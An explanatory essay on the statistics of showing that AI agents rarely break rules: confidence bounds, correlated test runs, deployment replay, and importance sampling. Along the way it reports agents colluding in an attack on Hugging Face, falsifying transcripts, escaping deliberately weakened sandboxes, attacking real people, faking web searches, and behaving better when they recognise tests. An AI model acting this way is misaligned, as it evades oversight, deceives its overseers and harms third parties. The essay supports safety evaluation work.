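Engineers reached these conclusions about ordinary software decades ago. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, which is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

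Developers may not be able to avoid such a test by extrapolating from the way failures decline as they remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern of diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

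Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that after software runs for some period without failing, an observer who started with no opinion about it should give even odds that it will run for another period of the same length without failing. Under the company's 1% limit, their formula requires a test 99 times as long as the deployment, compared with 298 times for the confidence bound. The two methods define confidence differently, but both require a test too long to be practical.

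The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the zero-failure formula to calculate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

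In a mailing-list exchange in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", because nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND report is about whether to permit mass operation in the first place. Evidence from 100,000 cars already on the road would come too late for that decision. Jones's objection is stronger for agents, since a company can copy an agent far more cheaply than it can build a car. But more copies would not change the factor of 300, which concerns the number of runs.

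Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process each one quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, a demonstration at the aviation level takes only 16 days. A specialised agent that will perform 1,000 runs over its life comes close to this case. It needs 298,000 clean tests to meet the 1% limit, which the company's 1,000 copies could finish in about two days. So the infeasibility argument applies to agents deployed at large scale or held to very strict limits, but testing can be feasible for a small deployment.

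Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program judging the results can be trusted. If there is a 1% chance that the office agent's test database was failing to log deletions, another billion clean runs will not reduce that chance. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that later writers had attributed to them, because what can feasibly be claimed depends on the system and the evidence available.

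Another reply is that nobody relies on testing alone. Zhao and colleagues show that well-founded confidence held before testing can make some claims feasible to support, although they expect certain targets to remain out of reach.

### Runs that share a cause

These sample sizes assume that runs are independent. Suppose the company's 3,000 clean runs consist of 100 tasks repeated 30 times each. If violations come from randomness in the model's sampling, the repeats are nearly as informative as new tasks. If the agent always violates the rule on certain tasks and never on the others, 29 of every 30 runs add no information. The test then amounts to 100 runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 3%.

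The standard correction for partly related runs divides their number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per task and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same task. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 770 independent runs. A test with no violations can't be used to estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same, so the safe choice is to count each independently drawn task once.

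Tasks can be related even when their wording differs. If a program generates 3,000 tasks by changing the names and dates in 20 templates, a fault that depends on the structure of the task gets only 20 chances to appear. A shared environment causes the same problem, as in the earlier example of a test office whose approval service never times out. All the runs also share a model version. This doesn't weaken a claim about that version, but the whole campaign counts as only one observation about future versions.

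Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied nuclear plant protection systems and autonomous vehicles, and found that assuming test runs are independent gives cautious results only sometimes. In some of their scenarios, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. This is probably because scattered failures suggest the runs are independent, whereas a clean record could also come from runs that all succeed or fail together.

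### Agents that fail together

Independence also matters when a developer combines two safeguards. Suppose a second agent reviews every deletion that the office agent proposes. The developer shows, with about 90,000 clean tests for each claim, that the office agent proposes an unapproved deletion in at most one run in 30,000 and that the reviewer lets through at most one such proposal in 30,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives roughly one in a billion, which would take about three billion clean runs to show directly, but the multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent.

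The multiplication is valid only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's. If both agents use similar models and both read an empty reply as approval, the reviewer will tend to fail in the runs where it is needed. The reviewer's tests may not show this, because they measure its average performance on whatever unapproved deletions the testers supplied. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to having several separately written programs vote. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave one million inputs to 27 versions of a program and found far more simultaneous failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Showing that two versions almost never fail together requires testing them together, which again takes the original sample size.

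The agents in these examples fail together because they have similar weaknesses, but agents can also influence one another directly. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, intending each to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone. These violations had a largely common origin, so treating them as 700 independent draws would badly misstate how much we can learn from the evaluation about the violation rate.

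Group failures also make a clean test much weaker evidence that violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's violations occur only in groups of 700, at an average rate of one violation per million runs. A group then forms about once in 700 million runs. If violations were independent, three million runs would come out clean only 5% of the time, but with these groups they come out clean 99.6% of the time. Testing agents one at a time could miss the problem entirely, since these violations never occur in a lone agent. If agents will share any system in use, the natural unit to sample is a whole group of agents running together, and a developer can run far fewer group tests than single-agent tests.

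METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A count of violations based on the agents' own record would rely partly on falsified information.

### A certificate for choosing tools

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to one part of an agent's work, the choice of a tool. Its method, LLMCert-T, tests how an agent chooses when outsiders can add misleading tools to the catalogue. A search program picks the ten tools out of about 300 whose descriptions best match the request, and a language model then chooses one of the ten. The agent does not carry out a long task, so the evidence concerns a single kind of step, repeated under attack.

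A statistical bound needs a stated distribution, and Yeon and colleagues specify theirs in detail. Each trial draws a request and runs for up to ten rounds. In every round, another language model writes five new tools, taking into account the agent's choice in the previous round. Depending on the test, a program then copies the inputs of a real tool, replaces letters with lookalikes, or adds labels such as "v2" and "[official]". The trial counts as a success only if the agent makes a satisfactory choice in every round. A language model judges the choices, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93% of 200 audited outcomes.

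For each test, the researchers pooled 1,000 trials from five batches of 200. Results varied between batches no more than they would if the trials were independent, so there is no sign of clustering by batch. Comparing batches cannot detect dependence common to all five, which used the same models and judge.

With the original catalogue, four open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters made a satisfactory choice 71% to 77% of the time, with 95% lower bounds of 69% to 75%. The upper bound on success fell to about 20% when tools inserted into the catalogue looked more authoritative than the real ones, and also when near-copies crowded the real tools out of the ten candidates. It was 65% when the inserted tools asked for administrator rights.

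The comparison with the original catalogue is somewhat unfair, because that figure covers one choice and the ten-round figure requires ten satisfactory choices in a row. After a single round, the upper bound for the authoritative-looking tools was 50%, still well below the clean result. The figures also depend heavily on the declared distribution. The ten-round bound was 39% with one inserted tool per round instead of five, and 9% with ten inserted tools per round. Since the tool writer adapts to the agent's choices, the certificate describes a stress test closer to an attack than to ordinary use.

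More importantly, approving a release requires an upper bound on failure, and this is a lower bound. Yeon and colleagues certify that the success probability is at most 20%, so the failure probability is at least 80%. This proves that the agent performs badly under the declared conditions, but a lower bound on failure can only justify stopping a release. A certificate that success is at most 99.9%, for example, would also be true of an agent that always fails.

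The same trials can give a deployer the upper bound it needs on the probability of failure. In the test with authoritative-looking tools, about 180 of the 1,000 trials succeeded, so the failure probability is at most about 84%. If an agent had no failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound would be 0.3%. A thousand trials are therefore enough to identify an agent that usually fails, but even with no failures, the upper bound is about three million times higher than the company's target of one in a billion.

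## Testing on tasks that resemble deployment

The upper bound from a clean test holds only for the tasks and environment the tester sampled. Suppose the office agent's developer writes test tasks from a list of features, and only one in 10,000 involves tidying up the customer list. In use, one in 1,000 tasks does. The agent makes unapproved deletions only while tidying, so its violation probability is ten times as high in use as in testing, and a longer test with the same mix of tasks would only estimate the lower probability more precisely.

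### Carrying a bound from testing to deployment

One correction uses the ratio between the two distributions. Suppose no task is more than C times as likely in deployment as in testing. With D_use and D_test for the two task distributions and p(x) for the chance of a violation on task x,

p_use = sum of D_use(x) × p(x) ≤ sum of C × D_test(x) × p(x) = C × p_test.

The developer can therefore multiply the upper bound from testing by C. If C is 10, the developer needs 30 billion clean runs instead of 3 billion to support its limit of one in a billion.

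This assumes that the tools respond the same way in testing and in use. If they don't, C has to cover whole runs. Suppose the approval service times out in one of every 100 tidying runs in use, but in only one of every 1,000 in testing. Tidying runs with a timeout are then 100 times as likely in use. Small differences also multiply over a long run. If each of 200 tool responses is 5% more likely in use than in testing, the whole run is about 17,000 times as likely in use.

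C is infinite if customers send any task that could never appear in testing. Even when C is finite, it is hard to measure. The company can count how often customers ask for tidying, but not how often they use each possible wording. The wording can matter, because Angell and colleagues found one request for which rewording multiplied the probability of a harmful answer by 300 million. If the company calculates C from broad categories, it assumes that the test tasks in each category are typical of the tasks customers send in that category.

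The other correction uses the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of runs. The violations are one such set, so

p_use ≤ p_test + d.

The bound holds even if some tasks never appear in testing, but it is useless for rare violations. If the developer knows only that d is at most 1%, the bound stays above 1% however many clean runs there are. A bound of one in a million requires d to be below one in a million. Ruling out even one missing kind of task at that rate would take about three million samples of real traffic.

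A developer can combine the two corrections. If the ratio C holds for all but a fraction δ of deployment runs, then p_use ≤ C × p_test + δ, because all the remaining runs might be violations. If the test leaves out 5% of real use, the bound cannot be below 5%. To get below 5%, the developer would have to add the missing tasks to the test or block them in the product.

### Replaying recorded conversations

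Real traffic is the obvious source of test tasks that keep C small. Williams and colleagues draw on it in a method they call deployment simulation, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists among the company's current methods. To forecast how a new model will behave, they use conversations with the model it will replace:

1. They pick user messages at random from the old model's recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest. The part they keep is the prefix.
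2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment built to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

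The method produces a point estimate. The main evidence for it comes from ChatGPT replies, some of which use tools such as a web browser, rather than from long agent runs. The method also generates only one reply per conversation. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but if an agent takes forty steps to reach a forbidden action, the method can reproduce that action only from a recorded prefix that already comes close to it.

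The 1.3 million conversations come from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer interface, the coding agent Codex and all conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

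### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, so the forecasts distinguished common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. The correlation doesn't measure whether the rates were right, since it would be just as high if every forecast were ten times too low. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

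A developer may mainly want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. The researchers compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past. On the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose real rate changed by at least half, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times out of 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times out of 13 (54%). The gap is large, but 13 predictions per method is a small sample.

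Williams and colleagues also registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 in advance. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the data they would use to check them.

The primary hypothesis was that simulation would forecast misbehaviour rates better than assuming they stay the same from one model to the next. Simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), so the hypothesis was not supported. Many rates had hardly changed since GPT-5.2, which made the assumption of no change hard to beat. Simulation's forecast was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least half.

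The researchers hypothesized that simulation would give better rate estimates than Challenging Prompts. It did so on 6 of 9 kinds, and the result was statistically significant (p = 0.047). But they found and corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation.

The last hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations. The researchers derived this threshold with a calculation much like the rule of three. They assumed that their audit would find any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that would appear 20 times on average, a rate of 0.00286%, has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten new kinds, the total chance of a miss is as much as 5%. The audit found nothing new, which gives an upper bound of about one in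 35,000 on each new kind. That is nearly 30,000 times the office agent's limit. The bound also relies on conversations recorded after release, and on an audit whose sensitivity the researchers have checked against only one real case.

That case was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The audit would have found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, however, the method's largest error was its forecast of calculator hacking, which was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

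A confidence bound would not have prevented this error. In about 200,000 simulated replies, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is roughly three cases, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.9 per 100,000. The real rate was nine times higher than that. The simulation differed from the product, so more replies would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

### Separating environment error from prompt error

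A forecast can be wrong because users write different prompts to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replying to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations
- S, from GPT-5.4 replying in the simulation to prefixes from its own conversations
- R, the real rate after release

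The overall error is then a product:

F/R = (F/S) × (S/R).

F and S use the same model in the same simulated environment, so F/S measures the effect of the different prompts. S and R use the same model with the same kind of prompts, so S/R measures the effect of the environment. The two errors can cancel. If the old prompts tripled the measured rate and the simulation cut it to a third, the forecast would look perfect because F would equal R.

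For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between their software for generating replies and the product's. A developer can make this comparison before release by replaying the current model on its own recorded traffic, since F is the only one of the three rates that involves two models.

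Older prompts gave slightly less accurate forecasts on average. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. These averages are for misbehaviour that occurs at least a few times in 100,000 replies. They are weak evidence about a rare violation that depends on a tool introduced last month, because older traffic would not include any use of that tool. The researchers similarly warn against treating their results as evidence about models with substantially new abilities to act.

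### Simulating the tools

Replaying an agent's tasks is harder, because a new agent may call a tool that the old one never called, and the recording won't contain that tool's reply. Connecting an unreleased agent to live systems would supply the replies, but it could cause the deletion that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tool replies. They tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees, choosing from runs for which they had the complete state of the code. This part of their work does concern tool-using agents. The simulator could draw on four resources:

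- the original run, so that an identical call can get an identical reply, including any fault that occurred at the time
- a copy of the code as it stood at that moment, in which the simulator can execute commands that don't need a network
- a searchable database of tool calls and replies from other runs
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the beginning of a run and asked it which of two continuations was real. GPT-5.4 had produced the real one, and GPT-5.5 had produced the other using simulated tools. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra resources, and 49.5% when it had all four. Random guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic with simulated tools, it also misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones.

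These results are good for estimating common misbehaviour, but estimates of rare events could still be far off. If two distributions are a distance d apart, the best possible judge is right at least (1 + d)/2 of the time. If the best possible judge were right 50.5% of the time, d would therefore be at most 1%. GPT-5.4 may not be the best possible judge, so d could be larger, and even 1% is 10,000 times one in a million.

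In the office agent example, an important error could pass such a test. Suppose the simulated approval service returns an empty reply in one of every 1,000 tidying runs, while the real service does so in one of every 100. The measured violation probability would be one in ten million instead of one in a million. But only about nine runs in a million would differ, so even a perfect judge's accuracy would exceed chance by less than one in 100,000. Comparing how often timeouts, empty replies and refusals occur in the simulation and in the real service's logs would reveal the problem much sooner.

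Some companies simulate the users too. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents at the bank Nubank with simulated customers and simulated tool replies. It compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four released versions, and the versions' average scores in simulation correlated highly with their real averages. But the correlation rests on only four versions, and the scores measure problems such as failed card replacements and wordy answers. Nubank uses the simulation to choose which versions to try live, which doesn't require it to reproduce real rates. The simulation does not test the bank's actual systems, and even 250 conversations without a forbidden action could not put the upper bound on the rate of such actions below 1.2%.

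### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Suppose the office agent treats an empty reply as approval only when it believes the customer is real. If it recognises every test, it will never make an unapproved deletion in one, no matter how many the developer runs.

If the agent suspects a test in a share s of test runs, and never violates the rule in those runs, only the remaining 1 − s of the runs are informative. An upper bound from n clean runs is then 3/((1 − s)n) instead of 3/n. The factor 1/(1 − s) is the ratio C, because runs in which the agent suspects nothing are that many times as common in use as in testing. C is 25 when s is 96%, and infinite when s is 100%. The calculation also assumes that the runs in which the agent suspects nothing are otherwise typical.

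In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings on whether monitors can still catch misbehaving agents. The 96% figure comes from a pre-release test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, so the factor of 25 is only an illustration. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the findings, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

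Counting the runs in which a model mentions being tested can badly understate how often it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Replaying real traffic removes many of the cues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own recorded runs as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs in each group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of that. This is strong evidence for replay with GPT-5.2 in chat, although a newer model may notice smaller differences.

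The evidence is mixed on whether awareness changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

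*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests and in real use, on long tasks where the agents ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The line that peralice added named behaviour as what was being measured, which may be why it had such a large effect.

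An agent that wrongly believes it is being tested can also cause harm. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

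A model's awareness that it is being tested could make a test result too low or too high, and published documents may not show which. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the safety documentation for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audited runs, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to an actual choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

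Evaluators can directly measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same tasks with and without a cue that they are tests, then comparing the violation rates. This works for cheating that happens in a third of runs, but a violation that happens once in a million runs would require millions of runs in each condition. Even then, the comparison would be unreliable if the model recognised the test without the cue.

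### Why a stress-test rate is not a deployment rate

Some tests put the agent in situations that invite a violation. Anthropic's Siren evaluation gives agents routine tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach. The sandbox has an intentional weakness, and something outside it would help the agent finish the task (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios.

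The 3.1% rate applies to runs that offer both an opportunity to commit a violation and a reason to do so. If a share b of real runs offers both, and agents behave in them as they did in the test, these runs contribute b × 3.1% to the violation probability. If b is one in 10,000, that is about three violations per million runs, compared with 31,000 if every run were like those in the test. If b is one in a million, it is 31 per billion. The test does not measure b or the rate of violations that happen without any temptation, so 3.1% is neither an estimate of the deployment rate nor a bound on it.

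The rate also depends on which event the tester counts. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests of recent Claude models in Siren, Anthropic's honeypot system. The models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used what they found in a misaligned way in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Describing the sandbox and its limits in the agent's instructions cut the rate of reaching outside by 68% to 96%. According to the report, Anthropic warns against treating the results as probabilities in real use.

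The choice of denominator matters just as much. In AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, researchers asked models to try to escape. Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, 凤凰网科技 reports, but it refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped this way in about 16% of all runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a more extreme example. An initial scan of 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts that this scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts, many from training and unrelated tests, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The rate was one in 47,000 for the initial scan and one in 120 million for the wider search. Neither is a deployment rate,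 since all four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests that a single partner had built and that a configuration error had connected to the internet.

OpenAI's chat data suggest that no fixed factor converts failure rates in stress tests into rates in real use, though such a factor would make stress tests much more useful. The figures below, from Williams and colleagues, compare the rate of hateful answers to Challenging Prompts with the rate in real use. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

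| Model | Challenging Prompts | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1,030 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |

GPT-5.4 failed about half as often as GPT-5 on the difficult prompts, but it produced hateful answers more than three times as often in real use. None of the four models produced extremist content in the stress test, but the rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

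## Importance sampling over the agent's own choices

Importance sampling estimates how often an agent would break a rule in real use by testing a modified version of the agent, called the proposal, that breaks the rule often. The tester weights each violation by the real agent's probability of producing that run divided by the proposal's probability of producing it. The tester must know this ratio exactly.

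### The reweighted estimate

Let P(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under the real agent and Q(τ) its probability under the proposal. The importance weight is w(τ) = P(τ)/Q(τ). After n runs of the proposal, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × the sum of w(τᵢ) × c(τᵢ) over the n runs,

where c is the checker's label, as before. If the proposal makes some deletion 1,000 times as likely, each run that contains it adds a thousandth of a violation to the count.

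The expected value of a single term is

the sum of Q(τ) × [P(τ)/Q(τ)] × c(τ) = the sum of P(τ) × c(τ) = p.

The proposal Q cancels in the expectation, so the estimate is unbiased. If the company repeated the test campaign many times, the average of the estimates would approach the true violation probability, however few runs each campaign had. This requires only that Q give some probability to every violation the real agent could commit.

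An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in any one campaign. Yang and colleagues split its squared relative error into two parts:

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's runs that contain a violation, so the first part is the error from counting an event of probability r. χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different violations, and it is zero if the proposal makes all of them more likely by the same factor. A perfect proposal would produce only violations, in the same proportions as the real agent. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. But building that proposal requires already knowing p, so practical methods only approximate the perfect proposal.

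### Why the environment cancels

For an agent, P(τ) includes probabilities that nobody can calculate, such as the chance that a customer words a request in a certain way. If the agent and the proposal get their tasks from the same distribution and use the same tools, these probabilities appear in both P and Q. With κ for the proposal's distribution over its next step,

w(τ) = [D(x) × π(a₁ | x) × e(r₁ | x, a₁) × …] / [D(x) × κ(a₁ | x) × e(r₁ | x, a₁) × …]

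= [π(a₁ | x) / κ(a₁ | x)] × [π(a₂ | x, a₁, r₁) / κ(a₂ | x, a₁, r₁)] × …

The terms for the task distribution D and the tool replies e cancel in the weight. Each step is a string of tokens, so the weight is the product of the probability ratios for each token the model wrote. Angell and colleagues give the matching formula for conversations, where the terms for the user's turns cancel if the same simulator writes them for both models, but they leave experiments on it to future work.

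The product of ratios must include the model's hidden reasoning. Suppose the proposal is 1,000 times as likely as the agent to write "the approval service must be retired" in its reasoning, and both models are equally likely to delete records after writing it. The ratio for the delete call alone is 1, so a tester who left out the reasoning would overestimate the probability of this kind of violation 1,000-fold.

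The tester therefore needs the probability that each model gave to every token, at the sampling settings the company will use after release. A developer can get these for its own model, but a customer who sees only the text usually can't. The method is also of little use for an agent at temperature zero. Any run containing a token other than the agent's top choice has a weight of zero, and the remaining variation comes from causes such as rounding, for which the token probabilities are unknown.

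The tools must be resettable, because a good proposal deletes records in a large share of its runs. Restoring the database after each run also keeps the cancellation valid. If a run starts with a database that the previous run emptied, the tools will return different results than they would for the real agent.

Changing only the agent does not help much when violations are rare for reasons outside the agent. In the first invented example, the approval service timed out in one of every 100 tidying runs, and the agent misread the empty reply one time in ten. Even if the agent were changed to misread it every time, the violation rate would rise only tenfold. The tester could also make the simulated service time out in half of the tidying runs. The environment's probabilities would then no longer cancel in the weight, and each run with a timeout would need an extra factor of (1/100)/(1/2), or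 1/50. This requires knowing how often the real service times out. Testers can also change how often they sample each task and correct for it in the same way.

### A ten-step example

Suppose the rarity comes entirely from the agent's own choices. Every run has ten steps, and at each step the office agent makes the forbidden delete call with probability one in 10 million. The probability that a run contains a violation is then almost exactly one in a million. The proposal makes the call with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise behaves like the agent. The tester stops a run at the first forbidden call, since the run's label is then final.

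A violation at step k has the weight

w = (10⁻⁷ / 0.1) × (1 / 0.9)ᵏ⁻¹,

to a very good approximation. The first factor is for the forbidden call, and the second is for the earlier steps, at which the proposal was slightly less likely than the agent to do something harmless. The weight rises from 1.0 in a million at step 1 to 2.6 in a million at step 10.

About 65% of runs sampled from the proposal contain a violation (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so 128 runs contain about 83 violations. The average square of a term in the estimate is 1.68 × 10⁻¹², which gives a relative error of √(1.68 − 1)/√128, or about 7%. Naive sampling would need about 190 million runs to be as precise. If the tester let each run continue to the tenth step and included every step in its weight, the error would rise to 11%, because choices made after the violation add noise to the weight.

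### Why long runs need so many samples

That proposal differs from the agent only in how often it makes the forbidden call. A real proposal will also change choices unrelated to deletion. Suppose the agent uses each of two harmless phrasings half the time, and the proposal uses the first one 60% of the time. Each choice between them multiplies the weight by 0.83 or 1.25. After 1,000 choices, two runs that commit the same violation can have weights that differ by many orders of magnitude.

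Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, calculated how many samples this takes. Let P_v be the distribution of the real agent's violating runs, and let

L = the average of log[P_v(τ)/Q(τ)] over those runs.

L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the logarithms are mostly close to their average, about e^L samples are necessary and sufficient. For naive sampling, Q equals P and the ratio is always 1/p, so e^L is also 1/p. In the ten-step example, e^L is only 1.6, so a handful of runs would give the right order of magnitude.

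L is a sum over the choices in a run, so the required number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the run. Each choice of phrasing adds 0.0204 to L:

| Harmless choices shifted from 50% to 60% | Runs needed, relative to no shift |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times |
| 100 | 7.7 times |
| 500 | 27,000 times |
| 1,000 | 730 million times |

An agent can write thousands of tokens in a run, so even slight changes to unrelated choices would make the method useless. The proposal has to leave nearly everything unchanged except the choices that lead to the violation. It can do this by switching back to the real agent partway through the run, since every later ratio is then exactly 1. Angell and colleagues use such a switch in their proposals for text.

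Chatterjee and Diaconis show that with far fewer than e^L samples, the estimate will probably be too low, because much of the true probability lies in runs that the proposal rarely produces, and a small sample contains none of them. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) arrives at the same sample size and also analyses what happens with fewer samples.

### A second route to deletion

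Suppose the ten-step agent has another way to delete records. With probability nine in a million, its first step runs a cleanup script that removes duplicates without approval. The true violation probability is now ten in a million. The tester designed the proposal to make the delete call more likely, so the proposal runs the script only as often as the agent does.

Only about one campaign in 870 includes a script run among its 128 runs of the proposal. In the others, the estimate is still one in a million, ten times too low, and the reported error is still about 7%. When a script run does occur, its weight is 1, because both models are equally likely to run the script, so it adds 1/128 to the estimate and makes it about 780 times too high. The estimate is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates, but its true standard error is about 27 times the violation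 probability.

The usual checks don't reveal the problem. The weights of all the runs, including harmless ones, should average about 1, and here they do. A small reported variance doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any threshold, the reported variance will probably fall below it by some sample size that depends only on the threshold, while the sample size needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large. They suggest checking whether the largest weight is a tiny share of the total, such as 1%, but they also give a counterexample with the same structure as the cleanup script. One outcome has half of the real probability, the proposal almost never produces it, and all the weights in an ordinary sample are equal. Yang and colleagues concede that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

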